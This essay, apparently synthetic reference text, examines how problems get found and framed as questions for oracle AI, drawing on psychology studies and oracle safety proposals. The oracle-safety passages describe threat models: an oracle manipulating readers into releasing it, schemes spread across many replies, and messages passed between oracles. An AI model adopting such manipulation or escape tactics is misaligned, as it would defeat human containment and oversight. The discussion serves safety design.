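# Problem finding and question formulation in oracle AI

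## Oracles, and problems that do not arrive as questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as an AI "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI*. An oracle is usually contrasted with an agent, which pursues goals through its own actions. An oracle asked how to cut a city's traffic returns a plan, whereas an agent given the same task might start retiming the lights. A chat model without tools is close to an oracle, but it stops being one when somebody connects it to a browser and an email account.

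Oracle AI began as a safety measure. A very capable system with flawed goals could do a great deal of damage, and it would have fewer ways to do so if it could only answer questions. But according to LessWrong's summary, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any oracle would behave like an agent internally, because picking the few correct beliefs out of the many incorrect ones already means pursuing a goal, one that more computing power would help it reach.

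The definition restricts an oracle's output but not its input, so an oracle could read every newspaper and hospital record in a country. The LessWrong entry gives a rough taxonomy by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey. A "question-answerer" gathers data about the world and also takes a question. An "advisor" has one informal question built in, roughly "what ought we to do?", and a "predictor" turns a body of data into probabilities for future data. In all three cases, somebody outside the system decides what it works on by typing a question, building one in or choosing the data.

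Often, an oracle's user already has a question, such as what the boiling point of acetone is. But many problems start as a vague unease, or as separate facts known to different people, and somebody has to turn them into a question before an oracle can help. Psychologists call this work problem finding, which means noticing, choosing and stating a problem rather than being given one.

### Presented, discovered and created problems

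In his best-known study, the psychologist Jacob Getzels and his colleague Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched art students set up a still life. Getzels distinguished presented problems from discovered ones, and most later work starts from this distinction. Abdulla's dissertation on problem finding and creativity, *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis* (2016), quotes his definitions. A presented problem has a known formulation, method of solution and solution, while a discovered problem does not yet have any of these. Getzels later added problems that do not exist until a person invents them, which others call created problems.

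edcircuit's *Connecting Creativity and Problem Finding & Solving*, an article for teachers by Pronita Mehrotra, offers an everyday example of each. A teacher who asks what three apples and two oranges cost, at 50 and 30 cents apiece, has presented a problem. A child who asks why snow melts has discovered one. Sudoku is a created problem, since nobody was stuck on a Sudoku before Howard Garns devised the puzzle.

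The snow example fits the definition badly, because any physics teacher knows the answer. Getzels addressed this in 1982 by listing ten kinds of problem situation and asking who knows what in each. Three begin with a given problem, for which the solver knows a method, only other people do, or nobody does. In five more, the problem exists but the solver has yet to identify it, and other people may or may not have already done so. The last two cover invented problems. So whether a problem counts as discovered depends on the solver. The child discovered the snow problem even though it was already in a textbook. This matters for AI systems because their training data contain many problems that other people found.

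Researchers do not use consistent terms for problem finding. Abdulla counted thirteen across 199 works, including problem posing, problem construction and problem framing, and Getzels used four of them in a single article.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

A second distinction comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought a formal definition impossible and gave six marks instead. A problem is well structured to the extent that:

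1. there is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it;
2. the solver can represent the starting point, the goal, and every state it might reach or consider on the way;
3. it can also represent the moves between those states, including moves it may think about but cannot legally make;
4. anything it could learn about the problem fits into a representation of this kind;
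5. if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation captures the effects of each action with complete accuracy;
6. all of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

River-crossing puzzles meet Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem, but designing a house fails nearly all of them. The architect begins with no test for a good house and no limit on what might go into one. Simon's list of possible materials includes ice and camel's hides. Plans and models also predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Simon doubts he intended.

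Simon then argued that the standard examples of well-structured problems are not well structured either. Choosing one chess move may be well structured, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. A mathematician stuck on a proof may borrow an idea from another field that no list of permitted moves included. Simon concluded that the world supplies ill-structured problems, which become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers".

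Simon was optimistic about what this meant for AI. The architect in his example works on one small, fairly well-structured piece of the house at a time, while a second process, which Simon called a noticing and evoking mechanism, detects familiar features and retrieves related knowledge from memory. Thinking about the heating, for example, reminds the architect of the coldest night to plan for, which becomes a new requirement. The problem is therefore well structured from minute to minute, although it is ill structured over the month. Simon thought a machine could do the same by alternating between solving and remembering, with no new kind of process. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reviewed this claim after forty years of further research and supported it, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems become more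 ill structured.

Getzels's distinction concerns where a problem came from, while Simon's concerns how well structured it is once somebody is working on it. The two are easy to confuse because the fruit sum is at the easy end of both. The architect's problem is thoroughly ill structured, even though a client presented it. Conversely, one of Getzels's ten situations is a problem that nobody has identified but that a standard method will solve once somebody does. For example, a shopper who senses that the total on a receipt is too high has discovered a problem that addition can solve.

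The blurring shows up in recent writing about AI. The essay *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) describes ill-structured problems as problems that someone must formulate before trying to solve them. Simon's architect instead starts with a half-stated problem and keeps working out the rest until the house is nearly designed. If Simon is right, an oracle that copes well with a vague request has shown that it can handle missing structure, but not that it could have come up with the request itself.

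### A town whose children are falling ill

In a hypothetical town of nine thousand people, a few dozen children develop stomach pains and tiredness over one spring. The town has access to an oracle that knows all of medicine and answers truthfully. A good deal has to happen before anyone can ask it a useful question.

- Somebody has to see the cases side by side. Each parent sees one sick child, each of the town's doctors sees a handful, and the school secretary sees absences without diagnoses.
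- Somebody has to suspect that the number is odd, which takes some sense of how many children are ill in an ordinary spring.
- Somebody has to judge that it matters, enough to spend time on it and perhaps to frighten people over nothing.
- Somebody has to guess what kind of thing could explain it. An infection is one candidate. So are the water, mould in a school building, and a new school nurse who writes down complaints that the old one ignored.
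- That guess tells people which facts to collect. Home addresses matter a great deal if the water is to blame and hardly at all if the new nurse is.
- Finally somebody has to put the concern into words that an answer could satisfy.

The wording of a question alone can make the oracle valuable or nearly useless. "What causes stomach pain in children?" gets a long and accurate list. "Is there an infection that would explain these symptoms in all of these children?" might get a truthful "no", and the relieved town could drop the matter while the children go on drinking from the same well. A public health doctor would ask what the sick children have in common that their healthy classmates lack, and would attach names, dates and addresses. The three questions are about equally hard for the oracle, and most of the difference between the answers comes from what people did before they typed the question.

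The items on the list fall into three stages. Noticing covers the first two, connecting the cases and seeing that they look wrong. Choosing means judging that the matter deserves attention and guessing what kind of cause to pursue first, which determines which question is worth asking. Stating, or question formulation, means turning the concern into a question whose answer can be recognised, and including the facts needed to answer it.

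Researchers have divided the process in other ways. Abdulla's review reports one scheme with four skills and proposes another with five processes. These run from problem discovery, which relies mostly on generating ideas, to problem definition, which relies mostly on evaluating them. Abdulla concedes that these processes are hard to observe and that researchers have to infer them. A division into three stages is cruder, but each stage leaves something an outsider can check: a remark that something is off, a decision to look into it, and a sentence with a question mark. The order of the stages is loose, so the town's doctor may try to word the question, realize she doesn't know what an ordinary spring looks like, and go back to counting.

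All three stages involve relevance work, which means deciding what matters enough to notice, ask about or report. The secretary does it when she mentions the absences to a doctor instead of filing them, and the doctor does it when she collects addresses and ignores shoe sizes. The oracle may also have to do it. If the town asks only about infections, and the oracle has also read a laboratory report on the well, it has to decide whether the well is relevant enough to mention, because the answer is not in the literal question.

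Simon's noticing mechanism is a good account of the architect's relevance work. It works by recognising features of a problem already under way, and the architect has one from the moment the client sits down. But in the town, nobody has a problem under way at the start, when there are only children with stomach aches in different houses.

### Whose competence is it?

Suppose the public health doctor types her question and the oracle replies that the sick children all live in homes that draw on one well, and that their symptoms fit lead poisoning. Most people would say the oracle solved the mystery. There are two ways to understand that success, and they lead to different expectations of oracles in general.

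On one view, an oracle can be competent on open-ended problems, this one included. Simon's analysis supports this view. In 1973 he thought AI programs mainly lacked a very large memory whose contents the problem itself could trigger, and today's language models have something similar. If seeing what is relevant is a form of recognition, then an oracle given the clinic's records and asked a broad enough question, such as "Is anything wrong in this town?", might get through most of the list unaided. The questioner would still have contributed something, though perhaps not much, by supplying the records and caring enough to ask.

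The other view is that the questioner supplies part of the apparent competence. *Problem Finding and Problem Invention*, a short abstract on creativity and AI, argues that inventing a well-behaved problem statement is often much harder than solving one, because the better the definition, the closer the solution and the more obvious the criteria for judging it. If so, the doctor did a large share of the work, and anyone who read the exchange afterwards would credit it to the machine. Ting and colleagues roughly take this view for now. They write that experienced researchers report that AI often falls short at finding problems, but they leave open whether that will change. Such reports are soft evidence, and these date from January 2026, which is a long time ago in this field.

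Simon and his colleague Allen Newell answered a stronger version of the second view, on which all the real problem solving happens while someone is structuring the problem. They argued that if this were true, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem, since its structure would carry over to the rest, yet people still find the later ones hard. Their argument shows only that some of the problem solving happens after the structuring. Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards, which is about all the second view requires.

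Both views predict the doctor's success, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. They differ on what happens when the question is worse, because it comes from a frightened parent who has seen one sick child, or when nobody in the town has thought to ask anything.

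## How oracle proposals leave the question to people

The researchers who proposed oracles wrote little about cases where nobody thinks to ask a question. They worried more that somebody would ask the wrong question and act on a dangerous answer. Most of their advice about questions therefore consists of restrictions, and most of these give the questioner more work.

### Rules for safe questioning

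In *Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 paper that defined an oracle, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the questions people could ask one into requests for a prediction and requests for the solution to a problem. The town with the sick children could ask how many more will fall ill by August, or how to cure the ones who already have. Both requests come after somebody has noticed the illness. A question that could be asked before then, such as "Is anything wrong here?", doesn't fit well into either group.

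Most of their rules are meant to prevent manipulation. An oracle in a sealed box still affects the world through what people do after reading its answers. If it has goals of its own and understands people well, it might word an answer so that the reader lets it out. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would get it released, and release earns it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle will give that output whenever it can.

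The 2012 paper rules out long, undirected conversations. A manipulative oracle could learn from each exchange how the person reacts, and could spread a scheme over many harmless-looking replies. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a small example of the second danger. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could get five bits from one oracle and five from another. But if they can't check the first half until the second arrives, the two halves might add up to a message that neither oracle could have sent alone. A conversation is a long series of such pieces, and people check very few of them as they go.

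Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also prefer narrow questions whose answers people can check and whose consequences they can reverse. A narrow question leaves less room for anything besides the answer. Checking lets people catch a falsehood before they rely on it, and if the check misses something, they can still undo what they did. "Is there lead in this well?" meets all three criteria, while "How should we run the town so that its children stay healthy?" meets none. The question about lead has a one-word answer that a laboratory can confirm, and a town that switched to bottled water because of a wrong answer can switch back.

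Another idea in the paper is to publish the list of questions in advance and ask only those that win a nine-tenths vote. This would guard against the oracle's owners asking how to get rich or stay in power. But somebody then has to write the list before any answers come in, so it won't include questions that people think of because of an earlier answer.

These are sensible rules for a machine that nobody trusts, but they get in the way of finding a problem together. For example, the town's doctor might mention to a well-meaning oracle that she has seen a lot of tired children lately. It asks whether they go to the same school. She doesn't know, so she checks and reports that they go to three different schools but mostly live on the same side of town. It then asks where those houses get their water. The conversation had to be undirected because neither of them knew at the start what the problem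 was. The doctor could not have narrowed the question or said how to check the answer until she knew what it was about, and by then most of the problem finding was over.

The rules still allow her some help. She could ask whether thirty such cases in one spring is unusual for a town of nine thousand. That question is narrow and easy to check, and she could use the answer to decide whether to keep counting. People can test a suspicion in small steps this way, but they have to come up with it themselves.

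Rules about questions may also focus on the wrong thing. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where Armstrong worked, once asked the readers of LessWrong for suggestions in a post called *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* One reader objected that safety also depends on at least five other things: the oracle's design, its goals, its background knowledge, its containment, and what people do with the answers. A question that is safe in one set-up could be unsafe in another. If so, the ban on conversation reflects distrust of the system, and people could drop it for a system they had good reason to trust. People already have long, undirected conversations with chat models every day, though those models are much weaker than the oracle the rules were written for.

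### Relevance in the answer

The same 2012 paper shows why the questioner cannot do all the work of deciding what is relevant. Suppose someone asks an oracle who won an election and gets back a list of atoms. Every entry may be true, and a physicist with enough time might even be able to work out the winner from the list, but the oracle has not answered the question. To answer it, the oracle has to work out what the person wants to learn and leave out nearly everything else it knows.

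Even a strictly limited oracle needs some model of what people care about. An oracle that can tell that a voter would like a name could probably also tell that a town would like to hear about lead in a well, though whether it should volunteer facts nobody requested is a separate matter. This makes it hard to read the restrictions as a judgement about ability. The proposals leave the question to people mainly because a badly motivated system could abuse the freedom to choose it, and they offer little evidence about whether a machine could choose well.

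An oracle's knowledge of people also makes the safety problem worse, because what lets it give a relevant answer is much the same as what it would need to manipulate them.

### Designs that fix what people may ask

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate instead of relying on the questioner's discipline. Both their designs do this by tying the oracle's reward to a question somebody specified in advance.

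Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the answer automatically. If *F* is the quantity that people asked about and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward is

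*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 when the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule that rewards accuracy, such as −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle does best by giving the value it would expect *F* to have if nobody ever saw its answer. An answer that talked its reader into opening the box would earn nothing.

For this to work, people have to specify the question so completely that a machine can score the answer without them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. The answer is useful only if people would run the trial whenever the system hid the answer, and would then report the result to the scoring system. A machine could not score an answer to "What is making the children ill?" as it stands. It could score an answer to "How much lead will the laboratory find in this well on 1 June?" if somebody had booked the laboratory,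 but people would only book it if they already suspected the well.

The oracle also answers a slightly different question from the one people had in mind. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, in a setting where predictions were partly self-fulfilling if people read them. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 once a prediction of 6 became public. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for those that people read. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects more generally that anyone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes they never will can be wrong once they do.

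The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list that people have written and believe to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the list is itself part of the question, and that the reward supplies the rest. If the list contains companies, for instance, and the reward is

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's rank by stock performance over the coming week, then the oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst. Nobody has to type "which stock will do best?", because the list and the formula already express it. In the town, a list reading "infection, mould, new school nurse" would make it impossible for the oracle to say "water". Adding "none of these" would help a lot, since it would at least tell people to go on looking.

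With this design, the questioner doesn't have to define success, because the reward can depend on a subjective judgement. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine using an oracle to choose a research project to fund from a list covering several fields. People fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and later reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, by whatever standard they like. A clever enough oracle could infer that standard without being told. However, someone still has to compile the list of projects.

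Heitzig's own proposal also returns such decisions to people. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A forecast of 10% would make itself true, as would 90% and, less stably, 80%. Her question gives the oracle no reason to prefer one of these, so by choosing one it would be making a decision about her future. Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of probabilities, using a mathematical rule that people fix beforehand. In a worked version of the example, the rule that yields the smallest consistent set gives mostly values between 10% and 26%, with a few up to 40%. A more even-handed rule, which must include every self-fulfilling answer, gives everything from 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice between the rules "a real modelling decision". It removes the oracle's discretion, but whoever sets up the oracle has to decide how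 pessimistic the founder's report will be.

### A contest for good questions

To find out what people could do with these two designs, Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, a post on LessWrong, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle: $350 for the best question for each design, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Armstrong acknowledges that with the safer designs, people can no longer ask whatever they like or "have long discussions to clarify terms". After seeing some early entries, Armstrong added that entrants must also say how long the oracle would run and how to calculate the outcome.

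The open-ended entries did badly. One reader submitted a dozen questions, including "Which global risk is neglected?", and was told that none could go to a low-bandwidth oracle without a list of possible answers, and that putting them to a counterfactual oracle with unrestricted output would be highly dangerous. Another person proposed "What is good?" and was told that the questioner would first need a way to score definitions of "good", which more or less requires already having a definition. A request for the oracle to list questions to ask it had the same problems. People might ask such questions before they have a definite problem, but both designs exclude them unless people first do a great deal of work on the questions.

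The winning entries divide the work in different ways. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020) reports that two readers shared the low-bandwidth prize. One of them, William_S, suggested having people list possible criticisms of a plan for building safe AI. The oracle would pick one, people would spend time on that criticism and on another chosen at random, and the oracle would earn its reward if its choice proved more useful to think about. Someone must already have thought of the criticism, at least in outline, for the oracle to pick it.

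The other winner, Wei_Dai, suggested asking where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The list of possible answers would pair every location on Earth with every kind of place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Nobody would need to suspect anyone, or even know that there had been a crime. The oracle would detect the crime, but it could answer only by choosing an item from the list. A similar entry asked for the most serious bug in a piece of software, and its list paired every location in the code with every type of bug.

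So people don't always have to notice a problem before they can put it on a fixed list, because they can sometimes generate the list mechanically. The town could pair every address with every common pollutant, ask the oracle which pairing would reveal the greatest danger to health if tested, and reward it after the test. The oracle might well identify the lead before any doctor became suspicious. People would still have to decide to look for pollution and choose how to measure danger, but that contributes much less than suspecting a particular well.

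Wei_Dai also won the prize for the counterfactual design. Armstrong wrote that the best suggestions for that design had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One of Wei_Dai's ideas was to have the oracle predict the most popular future posts on an AI safety research forum, as they would have been if nobody had seen the prediction. Another entry left the subject open. People would commit that, if the oracle stayed silent, they would write the most useful message they could to their past selves a week later, and the oracle would predict that message.

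For the town, the message might be "test the wells". But the oracle would give that advice only if somebody would have worked it out within the week, so it would just speed up a discovery people were about to make anyway. A longer wait would give them more time to find the problem, but it would also bring back the danger. A reader called cousin_it won $150 for noticing that if several oracles predict overlapping periods, a hostile AI built in the future could pass messages back from one oracle to the next.

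Only one prize-winner came close to proposing the conversation the doctor needed. Romeostevensit, who won $25 for a thorough outline of issues around oracles, suggested asking whether a question is malformed and, if so, how else to frame it.

Because the contest asked people to write the questions, it can't show whether an oracle would have written better ones. It is better evidence about the designs, because for every entry, however open its wording, somebody had to say in advance what would count as a good answer, or at least who would judge it.

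### Scientist AI

The best-developed current version of the oracle idea is Scientist AI, a proposal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a system with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain a body of data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They compare the design to earlier oracles and write that it evaluates answers "to given questions". In this basic form, the user supplies both the question and a candidate answer. The doctor would enter the facts of the cases and the statement "water from this well is making the children ill", and get back an estimate of the statement's probability.

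The system keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same result. Bengio and colleagues chose this because an agent needs memory to keep its goals from one moment to the next. They warn that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into later queries would start to turn it into an agent. A doctor who pasted the morning's exchange into her afternoon question would be taking a small step in that direction. The design therefore builds in something like the 2012 ban on long conversations, which was advice to users.

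The system does propose some questions, in the form of experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe science as a cycle in which data lead to competing theories, the theories suggest experiments, and the experiments produce more data. A component of Scientist AI would suggest the experiments, favouring those with a high expected information gain, meaning that their results should do most to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. People would then run or simulate them. Proposing an experiment involves forming a question, so the system would do a real share of that work. Given the town's records and several rival explanations, it might well propose testing the wells.

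Information gain measures how much an experiment would teach, not whether anyone needs to know it. An experiment that settled why moss grows on one side of a town hall could score as well as one that explained an illness among the town's children, if theories about moss were among those under consideration. Somebody has to choose the illness as the subject. Bengio and colleagues expect most investigations to stay within one field of science, which somebody would also have to choose. For the project they care about most, they write the questions themselves, asking whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how.

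The 2026 version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is stricter about what counts as a question. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement *y* is true given some context *x*, and each statement must have a definite truth value. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, but somebody would have to turn "Red is the best color" into a statement about who prefers red. This form suits the later stages of problem finding better than the stage of choosing a problem. "These absences are worth looking into" is arguably closer to the statement about red. The Predictor could estimate how likely a doctor is to say it, or how many children will be in hospital by autumn, but somebody has to decide which of those estimates should determine whether the absences are worth looking into.

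Once the system has a query, a component called the Explainer proposes further statements that bear on it, and the Predictor weighs them before giving its estimate. If the query is whether an infection explains the children's symptoms, the Explainer might propose lead as a possible cause. The election example calls for the same skill, and in both cases it comes into play only after somebody has asked a question.

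The 2026 paper also argues that serious, deliberate harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and that training which never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers is very unlikely to produce that pattern. If this is right, people could ask such a system a far wider range of questions without worrying that it was steering them, and much of the reason for the 2012 restrictions on questions would disappear. The argument does not cover queries designed to trick the system or people who misuse honest answers.

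By default, the user asks the questions. Bengio and colleagues write that any agency the system needs, "e.g., for creative thought", should go into a scaffold of ordinary code that surrounds the Predictor and that people can inspect. A scaffold could run through every address and every pollutant in the town each night and alert the doctor when a probability looked alarming, and a more ambitious one could make up its own questions. But the paper's safety result applies only to the Predictor, and the paper leaves the safety of such agentic scaffolds to other work.

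## How psychologists have measured problem finding

The oracle proposals rely on people to supply good questions, and some people are better at this than others. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tried to measure this difference and to work out whether finding problems is a separate skill from solving them. If the same people were always good at both, that would be a reason to expect an oracle that solves problems well to find them well too.

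### The drawing experiment

Most of this research goes back to the still-life study by Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi. They reported the main results in a 1971 paper, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014). Csikszentmihalyi had chosen art because an observer can watch a drawing develop from a blank sheet, including the false starts, without relying on the artist's memory.

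The 31 students were all men in their third or fourth year at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, and some had already won prizes in competition with working artists. Each came alone into a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, among them a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a floppy velvet hat and a polished gear shift. He chose any objects he liked, arranged them on a second table, and drew with no time limit until he considered the drawing finished. An observer sat in the room taking notes and photographs. Afterwards, 23 of the students said that these conditions differed little, if at all, from the way they usually worked.

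The researchers scored each student's behavior before he began to draw: how many objects he touched, how unusual his choices were compared with the other students', and how closely he explored the objects. For exploration, a student who only carried objects to the second table got 1 point. Feeling an object's weight or holding it up to the eye earned 2, experimenting with it (for example, looking through the prism or folding the hat into a new shape) earned 3, and doing both earned 5. They reasoned that a student who treats the drawing as a discovered problem will consider a lot of material before he decides what the drawing is about.

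While he drew, they also scored how much of the session had passed before the photographs showed the drawing's final structure, whether he switched materials or rearranged the objects, and how far the drawing departed from the arrangement in front of him. Five well-known artists and critics then rated each drawing from 1 to 9 for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had drawn it.

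The table gives the correlation between each behaviour and the judges' combined ratings. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Behaviour | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drawing: number of objects touched | .52 | .48 | .16 |
| Before drawing: unusual choice of objects | .42 | .35 | .22 |
| Before drawing: close exploration of objects | .58 | .44 | .34 |
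| While drawing: late arrival at the final structure | .08 | .09 | −.18 |
| While drawing: switching materials or rearranging objects | .37 | .22 | .01 |
| While drawing: departures from the arrangement | .61 | .44 | .37 |

Students who explored more before they started drawing tended to make drawings that the judges found more original. A total score for the three exploratory behaviours correlated .54 with originality. It correlated only .28 with craftsmanship, which could easily be chance with so few students.

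### Problem finding or just exploring?

The sample was only 31 students from one school. A correlation of .54 in a sample that size is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .23 to .75. Individual judges agreed only weakly on originality (.31), and one treated it as a matter of "honesty" and "naivete", but the average of all five judges' ratings was more reliable (.69). Noisy ratings usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so the judges' disagreement is not a reason to think that .54 is too high.

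The judges' shared taste for originality is more of a worry. Their ratings for originality and overall value correlated .90, so they hardly distinguished a good drawing from an original one. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels conceded that exploring might lead to success only in a culture that rewards originality, and they thought most periods of history had not rewarded it.

The scores are also partly circular. A drawing of a lens and a gear shift may look more original than a drawing of a book, however the student chose the objects. The strongest correlation in the table, .61, is for departures from the arrangement, and a student could earn points for those by adding objects that were not there, which the judges might well have found original in itself. But circularity can't explain the whole result. The judges saw only the finished drawings, so they couldn't know how many objects a student had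 touched or whether he had looked through the prism, and those two scores still correlated above .5 with originality.

It is less clear that these behaviours amount to problem finding. A student who handles twenty objects may be searching for a problem, but he may also be indecisive or just like gadgets. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels assumed that handling objects was a visible counterpart of what artists normally do in their heads, and warned readers not to conclude that handling many objects causes originality.

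One result counts against their theory. If problem finding means keeping the problem open, students whose drawings took shape late should have done better, but the correlation was .08. Yet in the introduction to the 2014 book, Csikszentmihalyi illustrates his measures with a very similar one, recalling that experts preferred the drawings that ended up looking nothing like their first strokes. The 1971 figures support the narrower claim that the better-rated students explored more and departed further from what was in front of them.

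The students in the experiment also didn't have to notice a problem, because each knew from the start that he was there to make a drawing. In the example of the town with the sick children, this would be like giving the doctor a stack of clinic records and asking her to find something worth investigating. She would still have a lot to do, but someone else would already have noticed that there was a problem.

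### What became of the students

Popular accounts add that the problem finders went on to have better careers, but they differ on the details. Keith Sawyer, who was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, writes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation, and that eight of the 11 who had done the least problem finding had left art altogether. But according to an extract from his 2012 textbook, which appears on the Dutch arts university HKU's *Problem finding in art* page, the researchers traced all 31 students and about half were no longer making art. Sawyer's newer account also gives the students a one-hour limit, which the 1971 paper contradicts. The figures of 27 and eight out of 11 are probably slightly more reliable because they are more specific.

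The dates are easier to reconcile. edCircuit dates the first follow-up to seven years after the experiment and the second to eleven years after that. *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success* (Kovar, 1983), a dissertation that draws on *The Creative Vision*, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's 1976 book about the study, dates the first follow-up to five or six years after graduation. Both could well be right, because the students still had up to two years of school left when they made their drawings.

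Eight out of 11 is a result from a small sample. If two of the eight had stayed in art, it would have been six out of 11, close to the share of all the students who left, which may have been about half. Success meant such things as gallery shows, a dealer, sales and a place in a museum. The people who award these belong to the same art world as the five judges, so the follow-up may partly show that people in this world kept liking the same kind of work.

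Money probably mattered too. In the book, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi wrote that the artists who lasted were "not merely luckier or more persistent" but also had the problem-finding orientation that creative work seems to need. However, Kovar reports from the same book that half of the artists still in the field had fathers who were professionals or businessmen, against 27% of those who had left, and that 62% had mothers with jobs, against 20%. A young painter whose parents can help with the rent has more time to become successful, however he handled the objects in the experiment.

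After eighteen years the results were more mixed. At least half a dozen of the men were becoming established artists, but Csikszentmihalyi recalls that some of the most promising students were selling real estate or remodelling old houses, and that one was a thriving plumbing contractor in New Jersey. The wider project had also included women, who had outscored the men on creativity tests and whose teachers had thought them more promising, but none of them was exhibiting or known professionally. *Managing a Creative Practice* (Barrett, 2009), a painter's master's project, quotes Csikszentmihalyi as saying that he found this research "more frustrating" as it went on. He decided that measuring individuals would never explain who produces creative work, and turned to studying the critics, teachers and institutions that decide what counts as creative.

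The case that early problem finding predicts a career in art therefore rests mostly on the first follow-up, which included a few dozen men at most. I would be surprised if the link were pure chance, but the evidence is much weaker than popular accounts make it sound.

### Repeating the experiment

Moore (1982) tried the same procedure on writers. Moore used two separate measures and teachers' opinions to choose eight creative and eight less creative middle-school students, matched by sex, grade and IQ. Each student looked over a table of 15 objects and wrote something based on them. *Problem Discovery, Divergent Thinking, and the Creative Process* (Runco and Okuda, 1988) summarises the version Moore published in 1985, and reports that the students who wrote the creative pieces had explored more objects. They had also written more words, so they may have just put more effort into the task.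 Comparing two groups chosen for being far apart in creativity also tends to make a relationship look stronger than it would in an ordinary classroom.

Rostan (1994), in *Problem finding, problem solving, and cognitive controls*, studied 80 male artists and scientists, some critically acclaimed and the others merely competent professionals. The acclaimed men spent a larger share of their time on finding a problem, which extends the result beyond students and art. But Rostan tested them after they had become successful, and their established reputations may have made them feel freer to take their time.

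Other studies got different results. Abdulla describes a 1976 study by Bouchard and Drauden that used a method similar to the Chicago one and found a negative relationship between formulating problems and solving them. In 1999 Brinkman had judges rate melodies that people had composed for well-defined and ill-defined problems, and found no significant difference in the ratings.

Even studies that used the same scoring could disagree. In 1975 the psychologist Patricia Arlin gave 60 female college seniors a problematic situation and scored the questions they raised. She compared these scores with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one prompt. The quality of a student's questions correlated with some of the divergent-thinking scores (.21 to .26), but the number of questions correlated with none of them. When Artley and colleagues repeated the comparison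 in 1980, the number of questions correlated with creativity (.47), but their quality did not.

*Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants, from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was .22 (95% confidence interval .11 to .32), so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other. The .54 correlation among the art students corresponds to about 29%.

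The results also varied widely around the average. In the dissertation version of the analysis, Abdulla calculated that almost 99% of the variation between results was beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. The participants' age, the field in which they looked for problems, and the aspect of divergent thinking that researchers measured explained some of this variation. Gender, the type of creativity test, and which of the many names for problem finding the researchers used did not.

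The results vary so much that the .22 correlation is a poor guide to what any particular study will find. It may also be inflated by fluency. Many of the studies defined creativity as divergent thinking, and some measured problem finding by counting questions or ideas, so somebody who writes long lists will do well on both.

### Is finding separate from solving?

A modest link between problem finding and creativity doesn't show whether problem finding is a skill of its own. Runco and Okuda tested this more directly with 29 teenagers at a selective summer programme in mathematics and science. Each student took three tests of divergent thinking. In the ordinary items, the researchers set the task, such as naming all the things that move on wheels. In the last item of each test, the students set their own task, for example by choosing a category, and then listed as many answers as they could.

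The students came up with more ideas for the tasks they had set themselves: about 25 against 16 on one test, 18 against 11 on another, and 14 against 10 on the third. The difference is less impressive because the instructions told them to choose something that would make it easy to think of ideas. Still, they had to foresee which category would be productive, which is a small part of problem finding.

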